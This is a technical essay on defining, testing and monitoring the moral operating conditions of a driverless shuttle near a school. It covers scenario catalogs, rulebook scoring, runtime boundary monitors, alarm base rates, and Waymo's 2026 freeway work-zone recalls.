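| Speed limit | A slower shuttle stops sooner and does less harm in a collision | Measured speed and position | Within 100 m of the gate, at most 15 km/h in school hours and 25 km/h otherwise | None. If two limits apply, the lower one counts | Town council |
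| Cabin-camera use | Passengers, some of them children, should not have to accept constant filming | State of the camera | Off, live or recording. Only "off" is normally allowed | Live, without recording, while a request for help is open | Shuttle company's privacy officer |
| Passenger needing help | A passenger has no driver to turn to | Help button, or an occupied seat at the last stop | No request, open or answered. With an open request, the shuttle may not leave a stop | Emergency services ask the operator to move the shuttle | Shuttle company's duty manager |

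The limits near the gate add little travel time. Driving the 200 meters takes 48 seconds at 15 km/h, 19 seconds longer than at 25 km/h. Limits tied to school hours will miss some children, such as those who leave an after-school club at five, but the rule about unaccompanied children applies all day and should cover many of them.

In the ISO hierarchy, the child and the shuttle's speed are both dynamic elements. School hours are harder to place because the standard has headings for zones and illumination but none for time of day. In the Chinese scheme, the camera would go under vehicle state and the passenger under passenger state. Each element in that scheme must have a name, a requirement and any relevant associations, so the team would have to add fields for the reason and the owner. The team would also have to add a place for governance conditions, such as who may authorize what.

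The last two rows conflict. The camera is off to protect passengers' privacy, so the shuttle relies on the help button and the seat sensors to detect a passenger in trouble. A passenger who faints soon after boarding cannot press the button, and on a 12-minute trip it could be nearly 12 minutes before anyone notices. An always-on camera with software that detects collapses would probably raise the alarm much sooner, and it would come closer to meeting the Chinese requirement for continuous identification. The town could reasonably choose either arrangement, but it should not leave the choice to the engineer who installs the camera. The table at least puts the two reasons next to each other and gives a name for each.

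The table also contains assumptions that the team should record separately, such as that the school keeps its calendar up to date and that software can judge height from a moving vehicle. The camera engineers may know that such estimates are poor when a parked car hides a child's legs, so it makes sense to involve them while the entry is still a draft.

### Adding probabilities to the tree

A tree-shaped taxonomy has "school hours" on one branch and "unaccompanied child" on another. It can show that both belong to the domain, but not that they tend to occur together. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that this limitation makes ordinary domain descriptions inadequate for testing systems based on machine learning. Ontologies can also record logical relations between attributes and so rule out impossible combinations, but they cannot express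 a tendency such as summer being warmer than winter.

Wiesbrock divides the domain into classes of situations and gives each class a probability of occurring. A complicated domain has too many combinations for anyone to fill in a separate figure for each and keep them all up to date, so the modeler specifies how common each value of an attribute is overall and describes the dependencies between attributes with simple functions. An algorithm then calculates the rest as a Bayesian network, a graph of how the probability of one thing depends on another. The September 2026 report demonstrates this for automatic trains, covering tracks, signals and weather.

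The shuttle shows why dependencies matter. Suppose it passes the school 40 times a day, 8 of them in school hours. An unaccompanied child is near the lane on half of those 8 passes and on 1 in 40 of the other 32. That makes 4.8 passes with a child on an average day, or 12% of the total. A team that treated the two attributes as independent would multiply 20% by 12% and expect a child during school hours on 2.4% of passes, which is about one a day instead of the actual four. The team would have the right daily total but would expect most of those passes outside school hours, so its tests would probably include too few cases of a child near the lane during school hours.

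These probabilities describe what the shuttle is likely to encounter. They do not blur the boundary, and they should not determine what it protects. Outside school hours, the shuttle passes children near the lane less than once a day, but each of those children has the same claim to a slow shuttle as the children there at half past eight.

Wiesbrock suggests dividing the domain into smaller classes until the system is about equally likely to fail in every situation within a class. If the shuttle's cameras miss children more often than adults, children need a class of their own. A moral ODD would sometimes need finer divisions, because the council would want the shuttle to treat a child and an adult differently even if the cameras detected both equally well.

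An average can also hide an injustice. In one of Wiesbrock's hypothetical examples, a train may fail to detect a person on the track at most once in 100 million cases. It fails to detect people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin twice in 100 million, which is 200 times as often. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly the permitted rate, so the system seems to meet its requirement. Wiesbrock considers this plainly unacceptable, citing the ban on discrimination in Germany's constitution, and wants testers to prove that the system meets the limit for each group. To do this, they fix the skin color in the model and calculate how often other conditions, such as weather and light, occur for that group.

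The domain description therefore has to include skin color as an attribute, even though no vehicle should drive differently because of it. The shuttle's team would need one more field stating whether the shuttle may act on an attribute or whether the attribute is included only so testers can compare groups.

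## Building a catalog of value-conflict scenarios and testing against it

A domain description lists the conditions in which the shuttle may drive past the school, while a scenario describes a sequence of scenes in which the shuttle and the people around it act. The condition "unaccompanied child near the lane" covers a child who waits for a gap, a child who chases a ball, and a child who waves at the shuttle to make it stop, and the shuttle should probably treat each differently. A scenario can also cross the domain's boundary, for example when a passenger asks for help while the shuttle is pulling away from a stop.

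Engineers already use scenarios to test whether a vehicle drives safely, and the EU uses them to approve driverless vehicles. For a moral ODD, the most useful scenarios are those where values conflict, because they show what the system gives up when it cannot satisfy everyone.

### Conflicts that are real and conflicts that are only believed

Rakow and colleagues, who proposed the value-aligned domain with its ranked goals, take their definition of a conflict from *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019). That paper adapts a theory by the peace researcher Johan Galtung, which describes conflict in terms of incompatible goals, opposing actions and inconsistent beliefs. Two road users are in conflict if each could achieve its goals with the other's help but they cannot both achieve all of them. A car's "beliefs" are whatever its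 sensors and software represent as true, and they may be wrong.

Damm and colleagues give the example of a car that has to change lanes to avoid an obstacle while another car approaches from behind in the next lane. The first car aims to pull in behind the other car if that car is fast, and ahead of it if it is slow. Its radar indicates that the other car is fast, but its lidar, a laser sensor, indicates that it is slow. No single plan suits both possibilities, so the first car has to assume a conflict. If the other car transmits its speed, the conflict disappears, because it existed only in the first car's beliefs.

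Value conflicts often involve no second driver, so Rakow and colleagues add an imaginary agent whose goals are the car's own moral and social obligations. The car can always ignore this agent because it can't block the road. The model can show that an obligation conflicts with another goal, but it doesn't determine how often the car may disregard the obligation before the car counts as misaligned.

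Testers can use the distinction between actual and believed conflicts to decide what to look for. A shuttle that mistakes a blowing plastic bag for a child has a believed conflict but no actual one, and it slows down unnecessarily. If the shuttle frightens a cyclist by passing legally but too close, there is an actual conflict that it doesn't detect. This second kind is harder for a test team to find, because the shuttle raises no alarm and its log looks normal.

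### Generating conflicts and showing them to people

Rakow and colleagues propose five steps for finding such conflicts before a vehicle is on the road. They illustrate them with cyclists who feel intimidated when automated cars overtake them:

1. **Provisional values.** Developers start with a rough, cautious guess at what people care about. They assume that cyclists want to feel comfortable, and they model a car that gives this little weight, so that conflicts will appear.
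2. **Interaction model.** They describe the goals, beliefs and possible actions of the car and the cyclist, including what the car takes to be a safe distance.
3. **Generated conflicts.** Software simulates the model or searches the states it can reach. It finds overtaking maneuvers that are legal but still cause discomfort.
4. **Stakeholder review.** Cyclists watch these maneuvers as animations or try them out interactively, with different lighting and road surfaces. They might point out that spray, noise or an obstruction also matters.
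5. **Refinement.** Developers correct the values and the model, then repeat the search and the review until the results match what people expect.

The case is hypothetical, but it suggests that most of the method's benefit comes from human review. An automated search could not have found the problem of spray, because the model contained no water. The software mainly produces situations specific enough for people to react to.

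Some conflicts can be found in the written requirements before anyone runs a simulation. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) expresses values as social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements that software can check for conflicts, and demonstrates this on a network of medical body sensors. Such a check might have flagged the conflict between the shuttle's rule that the cabin camera stays off and the aim of noticing a passenger who faints.

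### Repairing the design

Once a team has found a conflict, it can change any of the three sides. For the overtaking car, Rakow and colleagues suggest improving perception so that the car recognizes signs of discomfort, banning close overtaking, or relaxing the travel-time goal so that the car can pass at a greater distance. They say that one of these changes can be enough to remove the conflict.

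That seems too optimistic about perception. A car that recognizes a nervous cyclist can detect the conflict, but it still has to choose between the cyclist's comfort and the passenger's time. Better perception helps only if the car also has an acceptable alternative and a reason to take it. The ban is the easiest repair to test because a tester can measure the gap, but it may leave the car stuck behind the cyclist for a long time. Some experts in the Delft interviews thought a car following closely could also make a cyclist uncomfortable. A repair can therefore create a new conflict, so the team should rerun the whole catalog after each repair.

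### A standard with ready-made situations

A team can take some scenarios from existing standards. The international standard ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), goes through the ethics of driverless vehicles one situation at a time. It covers following distances, lane changes, congested roundabouts, pedestrian crossings without signals, other drivers who push in, and unavoidable collisions.

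Many of these are easy to turn into scenarios. ISO asks for gaps that are both long enough for braking and acceptable to people inside and outside the vehicle, and it advises against inching toward pedestrians in a way that feels unsafe. It also expects that pedestrians in busy places will soon learn that a cautious vehicle always gives way, which suggests a scenario in which people keep stepping in front of the shuttle and it cannot get through. A vehicle that cannot function as intended should alert its passengers, other road users and its operator, and should disrupt traffic as little as possible. To test this, a tester might simulate a brake fault when the shuttle is at the school gate. Stopping there would hide children from other drivers, but driving on would mean relying on doubtful brakes.

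The ISO standard's scenarios are more useful than its answers to them. It would let a driverless vehicle cross road markings, mount the sidewalk or move into the opposite lane when an emergency vehicle demands it, provided that this puts nobody in clear and present danger. This policy allows breaches of traffic law, but it is supposed to follow from a maxim that requires unsurprising behavior. The explanation of that maxim rules out illegal acts because others could not foresee them. If the shuttle crossed a solid line to let an ambulance through, a tester could not tell from the standard whether it had passed the test. The standard recommends checking every maxim for contradictions with the others, and a similar check on the policy should have caught this contradiction.

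ISO wrote the document as guidance, not as a test. It sets no requirements for the outcomes of decisions, and companies can certify themselves against it. A manufacturer could truthfully certify that it had considered emergency vehicles, regardless of how its cars then behaved. The standard also applies only to Level 5 vehicles, so the Level 4 shuttle is formally outside its scope. The town can use the situations in the document, but it has to write its own pass criteria.

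### Passing when no option is clean

In an ordinary test, the vehicle passes if it breaks no rule. In a value conflict, every option compromises something, so that criterion would fail every vehicle. Rakow and colleagues say that it remains an open question how to define when a vehicle has failed morally. A team can still test a good deal by specifying the outcomes it forbids, the priorities it requires, and the conflicts that the vehicle must pass to a person. Here are three entries from a possible catalog for the shuttle, with invented limits:

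| Scenario | Forbidden outcome | Required priority | Required handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slow cyclist is ahead and there is no room to pass | Passing with a gap under 1.5 m, or following within 5 m | The cyclist's space comes before the timetable | Tell the operator after 2 minutes |
| An ambulance is behind, with a solid line to the left | Mounting the sidewalk while anyone is on it | Letting the ambulance through comes before the solid line | Call the operator if the ambulance is still stuck after 5 seconds |
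| A brake fault occurs at the school gate | Driving on faster than 5 km/h | Keeping the gate clear comes before the passengers' convenience | Call the operator immediately |

Forbidden outcomes are the simplest to check. ISO recommends "bright lines", meaning rules that anyone can easily tell have been followed or broken. Requiring a gap of 1.5 meters is one example. If a scenario leaves the shuttle with only forbidden options, the tester should look at how it got there, since it may have been driving too fast ten seconds earlier.

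Applying priorities requires a way to compare bad options. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced the "rulebook", a set of rules in order of priority. Ideally, national regulation based on public debate would set that order. In *ScenicRules* (2026), Chang, Beyazit and colleagues use rulebooks to score simulated driving. Each rule has a weight of 2ᵐ, where *m* is the number of rules with lower priority, and a drive's error value is the sum of the weights of the rules it breaks.

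For the ambulance scenario, the town might rank not hitting anyone first, letting the ambulance through second, and staying behind the solid line and keeping to the timetable joint last. The weights are then 8, 4, 1 and 1. Waiting in the lane and blocking the ambulance scores 4, while crossing the line into an empty lane scores 1. The doubling means that breaking one rule always scores worse than breaking all the rules below it together. The shuttle passes if it takes the option with the lowest score, so the tester must first work out what the options were. If there was an empty bus bay beside the shuttle, for example, crossing the line was the wrong choice because pulling into the bay would have scored lower.

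A ranking can still fail to match what people want. Chang and colleagues compared theirs with human preferences between pairs of possible drives in 92 scenarios, and it agreed with them 80.9% of the time. That is close to the rate at which a typical individual agreed with the group, about 84%. Agreement rose to about 85% or 86% when they adjusted the order of priorities for each scenario. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard ranking rated swerving to keep a distance higher, but most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. This is a reason to set priorities for each scenario rather than for the whole catalog, although a company that sets them after seeing its own results could make any behavior pass.

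The wording of a rule also affects the ranking. When Chang and colleagues checked whether the car's center, rather than its whole outline, was on the correct side of the road, the preferred option changed in 69 comparisons.

They also ran two driving programs through simulations that searched for violations. The programs broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of the runs, depending on the program and the type of scenario. A test that counted any violation as a failure would have revealed little about either program.

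A handover passes only if the shuttle contacts the right person, explains the conflict correctly, and does both early enough for an answer to help. The catalog should also include conflicts that the shuttle is supposed to settle itself, because otherwise a shuttle that called the operator about every conflict could get a perfect score.

Testers should also rerun each scenario without the morally relevant feature. If the shuttle slows at the school outside school hours whether or not a child is nearby, it may not be responding to the child.

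### Everyday conflicts and crashes

Public debate about the ethics of driverless cars has focused on crashes in which the car must choose whom to kill. Researchers increasingly regard these cases as a poor guide to design. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, point out that they are rare in routine driving, and *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that they miss the complexity of ordinary driving. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports experiments with crash dilemmas but acknowledges that they largely exaggerate the decisions cars will face. It recommends studying more likely cases, such as overtaking slow vehicles or hurrying for a passenger with a serious medical condition.

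Everyday conflicts are worth testing first because they happen often. A shuttle that meets ten cyclists a day has 3,650 such encounters a year, so a small fault in its priorities would affect many people. Everyday conflicts also produce usable feedback, since a cyclist can describe how it felt to be passed.

The stakes in a crash are much higher, but a test needs a right answer, and people often don't agree on one for crash dilemmas. Where lives are at risk on both sides, ISO suggests protecting the larger group if the difference in numbers is clear, and otherwise protecting whoever the vehicle detected first. Germany's ethics commission prohibits offsetting victims against one another, so a shuttle could pass under one document and fail under the other. Going by the order of detection can also introduce bias, since adults get priority if the cameras detect them sooner than children.

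A few crash scenarios still belong in the catalog. Testers can swap the ages of the two people in danger and check that the shuttle's choice stays the same, without deciding which choice is right. Near misses are also useful because many have a clearly better option. Chang and colleagues built 27 scenarios from collision reports in California. They also describe a Waymo car that swerved into the next lane to avoid hitting a scooter rider who fell in front of it.

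### How many scenarios to run

One catalog entry can produce many tests if it leaves some details open. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) tests language models with 36 scenarios of this kind, covering 12 pairs of values in 3 domains. Each scenario names the two values in conflict. In one, a country plans a water project that would harm its neighbors downstream. The scenario has three possible projects, three benefits and three harms, which combine to make 27 versions.

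The shuttle's catalog might vary six features:

| Feature | Possible values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle behind | None, car, ambulance | 3 |
| Person near the lane | None, adult, accompanied child, unaccompanied child | 4 |
| School hours | Yes, no | 2 |
| Request for help on board | None, open, answered | 3 |
| Fence by the sidewalk | Yes, no | 2 |
| Weather | Dry, rain, snow, fog, low sun | 5 |

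That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 720 combinations. A computer could simulate them all quickly, but if people need 20 minutes to judge each result, the review would take 240 hours.

Engineers usually shorten such lists with combinatorial testing, which *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes as a cornerstone technique. They choose tests so that every pair of values appears in at least one test, rather than testing every full combination. The shuttle has 147 pairs, such as "ambulance and fog", and each test covers 15. At least 20 tests are needed because the four kinds of person and five kinds of weather form 20 pairs, and each test can contain only one of these. If chosen carefully, 20 tests can cover all 147 pairs. Covering pairs makes sense because, as *WM-Cov* (2026) notes, automated driving often fails through an interaction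 between context and behavior.

But some moral problems need three features. Imagine the shuttle at a stop on a narrow street where nothing can pass it:

- With an ambulance behind and a child on the sidewalk, the shuttle can drive on to a wider place.
- With an ambulance behind and a passenger's request for help open, it may not leave the stop, but it can pull onto the empty sidewalk.
- With a child on the sidewalk and a request open, it can simply stay where it is.

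When all three coincide, the child rules out the sidewalk, the passenger rules out driving on, and the ambulance rules out staying where it is. The shuttle could pass a test of every pair and still have no acceptable response to this case.

The features for vehicle, person and request have 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations. Twenty tests can cover at most 20 of them, so they miss at least 16, possibly including this one. All six features together have 593 triples of values, and 20 tests can cover at most 400. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes covering either pairs or triples, with extra tests at the boundaries. For the shuttle, covering every triple would take at least 60 tests, and covering every set of four values at least 180. It is probably better to cover the pairs and then add the triples that worry ambulance crews, parents and operators.

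Choosing scenarios by similarity can also miss morally important differences. Chang and colleagues picked 100 representative scenarios from 3,232 so that each omitted scenario differed from a chosen one in at most two of seven features. That works well for maneuvers, but a single feature, such as whether the person in the road is a child, can change the moral question completely.

None of these selections shows how often the shuttle would fail in service. Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial tests ignore how common each situation is, and gives a formula for the number of random, representative tests that a quality target requires. The result is about 3,130 tests if the town wants to show that the failure rate is below 1%, the true rate is about 0.5%, and the town accepts a 5% risk of error in each direction. Random tests would seldom include the ambulance, the child and the request together,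 so a town that wants to find rare conflicts and measure the failure rate needs both combinatorial and random tests.

The catalog would still be incomplete even if the system passed all 720 combinations. Each combination can unfold in many ways, and a child who waits is a different test from one who runs. The list of features may also be missing something, as the cyclist model was missing spray. ISO puts a complete list of ethical situations outside the scope of its standard. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving tests in industry, reports that practitioners had difficulty even defining a coverage target. A team might decide to stop when several review sessions in a row produce no new conflict, but the people in those sessions may have run out of ideas. If none of them uses a wheelchair, the team may not learn until the shuttle is in service that it tends to stop where the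 curb is too high for the ramp.

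## Detecting at runtime that a boundary is near or crossed

Once the shuttle is carrying passengers, it needs a runtime monitor to check whether the conditions of its domain still hold. Engineers and reviewers can run three checks, and people often treat a good result on one as a good result on another.

| Check | Comparison | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection | Current inputs with the training data | Software calculates a score many times a second |
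| Domain membership | The estimated situation with the written conditions | Software evaluates each condition |
| Fit with the moral reason | The written conditions with what they were meant to protect | People review cases |

### Comparing inputs with the training data

A typical out-of-distribution detector turns each camera image into a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the lists for the training images. It raises an alarm if the distance is above a threshold. Engineers might set the threshold so that 99% of ordinary images pass and the other 1% cause false alarms. Other detectors use the model's uncertainty, which is less useful when the model is confident and wrong.

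*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for detecting inputs that differ from the training data, and the reasons inputs drift away from it. One kind of drift is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), changes while the correct labels for a given input, *p*(*y*|*x*), stay the same. This happens when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. Unexpectedly heavy rain, a blurred camera or a vibrating sensor mount can also cause it. Some gaps in the training data exist from the start because certain situations are too dangerous or expensive to record.

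The review also shows why an alarm is hard to interpret. A trained model only approximates the ODD, so it can fail inside the domain as well as outside it. Hodge and colleagues give three examples for a car built for Europe. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the car's ODD. A rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not have learned the sign because it appears in very few training images. The model may also have failed to learn another sign because of the training settings engineers chose. A detector that compares images with the training data might raise no alarm for that last sign, since the data includes it.

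Hodge and colleagues propose using out-of-distribution detection to recognize when a system leaves its ODD. Bensalem and colleagues object that it identifies unusual inputs without determining whether the world is within the domain. The dispute is partly about terminology, because Hodge and colleagues define out-of-distribution detection broadly and want detectors to cover raw data, interactions between road users, and the wider context. But Bensalem and colleagues are right about detectors that measure similarity, and the difference is especially important for moral conditions.

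### Familiar scenes that the domain forbids

Suppose the shuttle passes the school gate at 20 km/h at 08:20 on a Tuesday, with no children in view. This breaks the 15 km/h limit on a school day but is allowed in the holidays. The camera images could be practically identical in both cases, so a detector that uses only the images could not tell the permitted pass from the forbidden one.

Giving the detector the date and time would not be enough, because training data records what people did, which may differ from what the council allows. If the data came from human drivers who often passed the gate at 20 km/h on school mornings, the situation would be familiar but still forbidden.

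Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving*, compare two roads with similar free space ahead. One is a highway with a jam in the right lane, where a car may use the space. On the other, a school bus is waiting and classes have just ended, so children may cross between parked cars and even the speed limit may be too fast. They note that whether it is a weekday or a holiday can matter a lot, and they think human drivers are still better at combining such information.

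An unfamiliar input can also trigger an alarm while the shuttle is still inside its domain. A child walking to a school party in a dinosaur costume may not resemble anything in the training data, but the shuttle's domain still covers the child. The alarm is a good reason to drive carefully, but it is not evidence that the shuttle has left its domain.

Once the monitor has a value for each attribute, checking them against the domain is simple logic. Estimating those values is harder. If the software estimates a person's height at 1.55 meters, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.1 meters, there is about a 31% chance that the person is under the 1.5-meter limit. The team has to decide how much confidence is enough, as it does for the exit conditions of a value-aligned domain.

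No sensor can detect whether the written conditions still serve their purpose. If the shuttle has to brake hard for an eleven-year-old who is too tall to trigger the height rule, the monitor has worked correctly but the rule has failed to do what it was written for. Reviewers can find such cases by checking records of hard braking, operator interventions and complaints.

Some changes leave no such trace. If the school opens a class for deaf pupils, who may not hear an electric shuttle coming, the right speed might change even though the inputs barely do. This is roughly the reverse of covariate shift, and the monitor could run for a year without raising an alarm.

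### Predicting an exit

A monitor that reports a domain exit only after it happens may leave the shuttle too little time to respond. The shuttle therefore needs a warning when the predicted time to the boundary is at most the time it needs to respond plus a margin.

A system can calculate when it will reach a boundary on a map. During school hours, the shuttle must have slowed to 15 km/h by the time it comes within 100 meters of the gate. Slowing from 25 km/h at 2 meters per second squared takes 1.4 seconds and about 8 meters, so it can start braking 108 meters from the gate. The start of school hours is just as predictable.

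People are less predictable. Outside school hours, a child 6 meters from the lane who walks straight toward it at 1.5 meters per second will come within the 2-meter limit in 2.7 seconds. The shuttle needs 2.1 seconds to slow to 10 km/h, which leaves 0.6 to recognize the child and predict the movement. A child running at 3 meters per second reaches the limit in 1.3 seconds, when the shuttle will still be too fast even if it brakes at once. The entry's 3-second allowance covers that case, but only barely if recognition is slow.

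Ullrich and colleagues note that nobody can predict other road users with certainty, because their goals and decisions are unknown. They report that cars behave more aggressively when they factor their own plans into their predictions of others. A shuttle might predict that the child will stop because the shuttle is coming, and so give no warning. For a moral condition, it seems safer to predict the child's actions without assuming the child will give way.

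A warning also has to give whoever receives it enough time to respond. If a remote operator needs 20 seconds to understand a scene, a prediction of where a child will be in 3 seconds is useless to them, and a prediction for 20 seconds ahead would be little better than a guess. The operator can get useful notice of roadworks, school hours or approaching fog, but the shuttle has to respond by itself to a child near the road. Some exits, such as a passenger fainting, cannot be predicted at all.

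### Stale and missing context

Many of the shuttle's conditions depend on information that its cameras cannot supply and that can be out of date. The exception for a fence relies on the map. If workers remove the fence and the map shows it for four more days, the shuttle will make 160 passes under an exception that no longer applies. If the head teacher closes the school early and the message doesn't arrive, the shuttle will pass a crowd of children at its ordinary speed limit.

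Wrong data can also come from inside the vehicle. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. The system would then read a warm day of 30 °C as 30 °F, just below freezing, and a monitor could correctly apply its rule about ice to a false temperature.

A practical remedy is to give each piece of context an expiry time and to allow the value "unknown" as well as "present" and "absent". If a seat sensor breaks, the system should record the seat as unknown, not empty. When the fence's status has expired, the shuttle should drive as though there were no fence until a camera or a person confirms the fence is there.

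Other people can also send the vehicle information about its surroundings. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, emergency officials in California may electronically direct a company's vehicles to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. These orders can cover hazards that are hard to recognize from the road, such as a gas leak. But a vehicle traveling at 25 km/h covers more than 800 meters in two minutes, so it may reach the scene before it has to comply.

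### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the shuttle's monitor gives a verdict on each five-second window of driving. In 100,000 windows, 100 contain a true violation of the rule about unaccompanied children. The monitor catches 95% of these and raises a false alarm in 1% of the other windows:

| | Violation | No violation | Total |
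|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms are real, or 8.7%. In general, if *b* is the share of windows with a violation, *r* the share of violations caught and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of real alarms is

*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* is 0.001, so false alarms outnumber real ones by more than ten to one even though *f* looks small. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99.9% of windows, compared with 99.0% for this one.

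The team can move the alarm threshold, but this trades one kind of error for the other. The figures for the high and low thresholds below are invented, like the rest of the example:

| Threshold | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Suppose each false alarm slows the shuttle and delays ten riders by 10 seconds each. Lowering the threshold from high to middle catches 15 more violations and adds 899 false alarms, which is about 60 false alarms, or 100 minutes of total rider delay, for each extra violation caught. Lowering it from middle to low catches only 4 more, with about 28 hours of rider delay for each. Many towns would accept the first change without much argument. The second is harder to judge, and depends on how likely a violation is to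 end in an injury.

False alarms delay riders, while misses endanger children beside the road. Riders will complain about a shuttle that keeps slowing down for nothing, but a child it passes too fast probably won't, so a company that follows its complaints will tend to raise the threshold. The council should therefore have a say in the threshold, as it does in the speed limit.

As with the train that detects people on the track, the team should check the monitor's misses for each group separately. If 20 of the violations involve wheelchair users, the monitor could miss 4 of those and only 1 of the other 80.

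The right threshold for an alarm also depends on what the alarm triggers. Slowing down 999 times for nothing may be tolerable, but an operator called that often for nothing would learn to ignore the alarm. The team could therefore set a low threshold for slowing down and a higher one for calling the operator.

### Waymo's freeway closures

In the best-documented recent failure at a domain boundary, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, drove into freeway construction zones. This happened within months of Waymo opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, a launch described in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (Walford, 2026).

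Waymo filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. It lists six incidents in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes to improve how its cars recognized and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

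Waymo's safety board decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 automated driving systems, all capable of driverless freeway operation. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reported that the entries into work zones had caused no collisions or injuries.

The recall remedy was mostly software. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other freeway hazards, and made cars slow down when they detect they *may* be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. The update began on June 16 and reached every vehicle capable of driverless operation by June 29. According to the filing, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on June 25, while Walford dates the return of rides to late July. Gizmodo reported that the company said it was resuming service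 across its whole area, "including areas with construction".

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back the traffic behind them. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

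California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The order took effect on November 11 and became public on November 17. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after the restrictions and fixes that followed May 18. Waymo also paused freeway service elsewhere. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where it had offered that service: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reported the pause on November 20.

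Waymo says that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and calls the episodes "largely isolated incidents". It also claims 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. These claims could all be true even if its cars cannot reliably recognize one particular boundary. Before freeways reopen, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no date for reopening them.

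### From cones to moral features

A freeway closure is a physical boundary that is fairly easy to sense. Cones and signs mark it, and road authorities often plan closures in advance. Yet Waymo's cars entered closures at least 16 times in seven months, despite two rounds of fixes. An out-of-distribution detector would probably not have prevented this, because cones are common on American roads and the difficulty was in interpreting what they meant for that lane on that day.

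The filing attributes the May entries to cars failing to recognize the construction zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If a car recognized the closure and entered anyway, a better detector would not have helped. A separate 2026 recall concerned flooded roads. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* describes a car that detected a possibly impassable stretch of water in April and drove on at reduced speed.

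The traffic break is the closest of these incidents to a moral case. The road beyond the patrol cars may have been clear, and a driver had to infer from the officers' behavior that nobody should pass. Waymo's June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only for cars that detect they may be in a construction zone. If there were no roadworks on that stretch of Interstate 280, the improvement would not have applied.

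The case doesn't measure how well a monitor would detect distress, embarrassment or a duty to help. But it gives reason to doubt that a monitor would recognize them reliably, because they aren't marked by cones or listed in a schedule as a lane closure can be. Some moral conditions are no harder to sense than a lane closure. The shuttle can check school hours with a clock and a calendar, and it can read the state of its own cabin camera directly. A team should prefer such conditions where they serve the reason for the boundary well enough, and get information about the others from people who know, such as the head teacher.

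Misses are also harder to find when the condition is moral. Workers and police notice a robotaxi in a closed lane, but often nobody notices that a shuttle has ignored a frightened passenger. If the monitor in the earlier example had the same error rates for frightened passengers, its 5 misses would be among 98,906 windows without an alarm. A reviewer who watched 1,000 of those windows at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any. To have a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to watch about 45,000 windows, or 62 hours of recordings, but the shuttle normally doesn't record the cabin because of its privacy rule. Posting a phone number inside the door might reveal more of the misses, because passengers could report them.

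## Keeping the system inside the boundary

A runtime monitor can report that the shuttle is about to break a condition, but a separate mechanism has to stop the shuttle. These mechanisms range from hardware that makes an action impossible to statistical limits on how often it happens.

| Means | What it can guarantee | What it needs to know | Moral conditions it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a capability | The machine cannot perform the act | Nothing while it runs | Prohibitions without exceptions |
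| Geofencing | The machine stays in an area, within the error of its position | Its position, and a current map | Reasons attached to a place |
| Envelope protection | Speed, distance or force stays within a limit | Its own state, what is nearby, and how it responds to commands | Reasons that come in measurable degrees |
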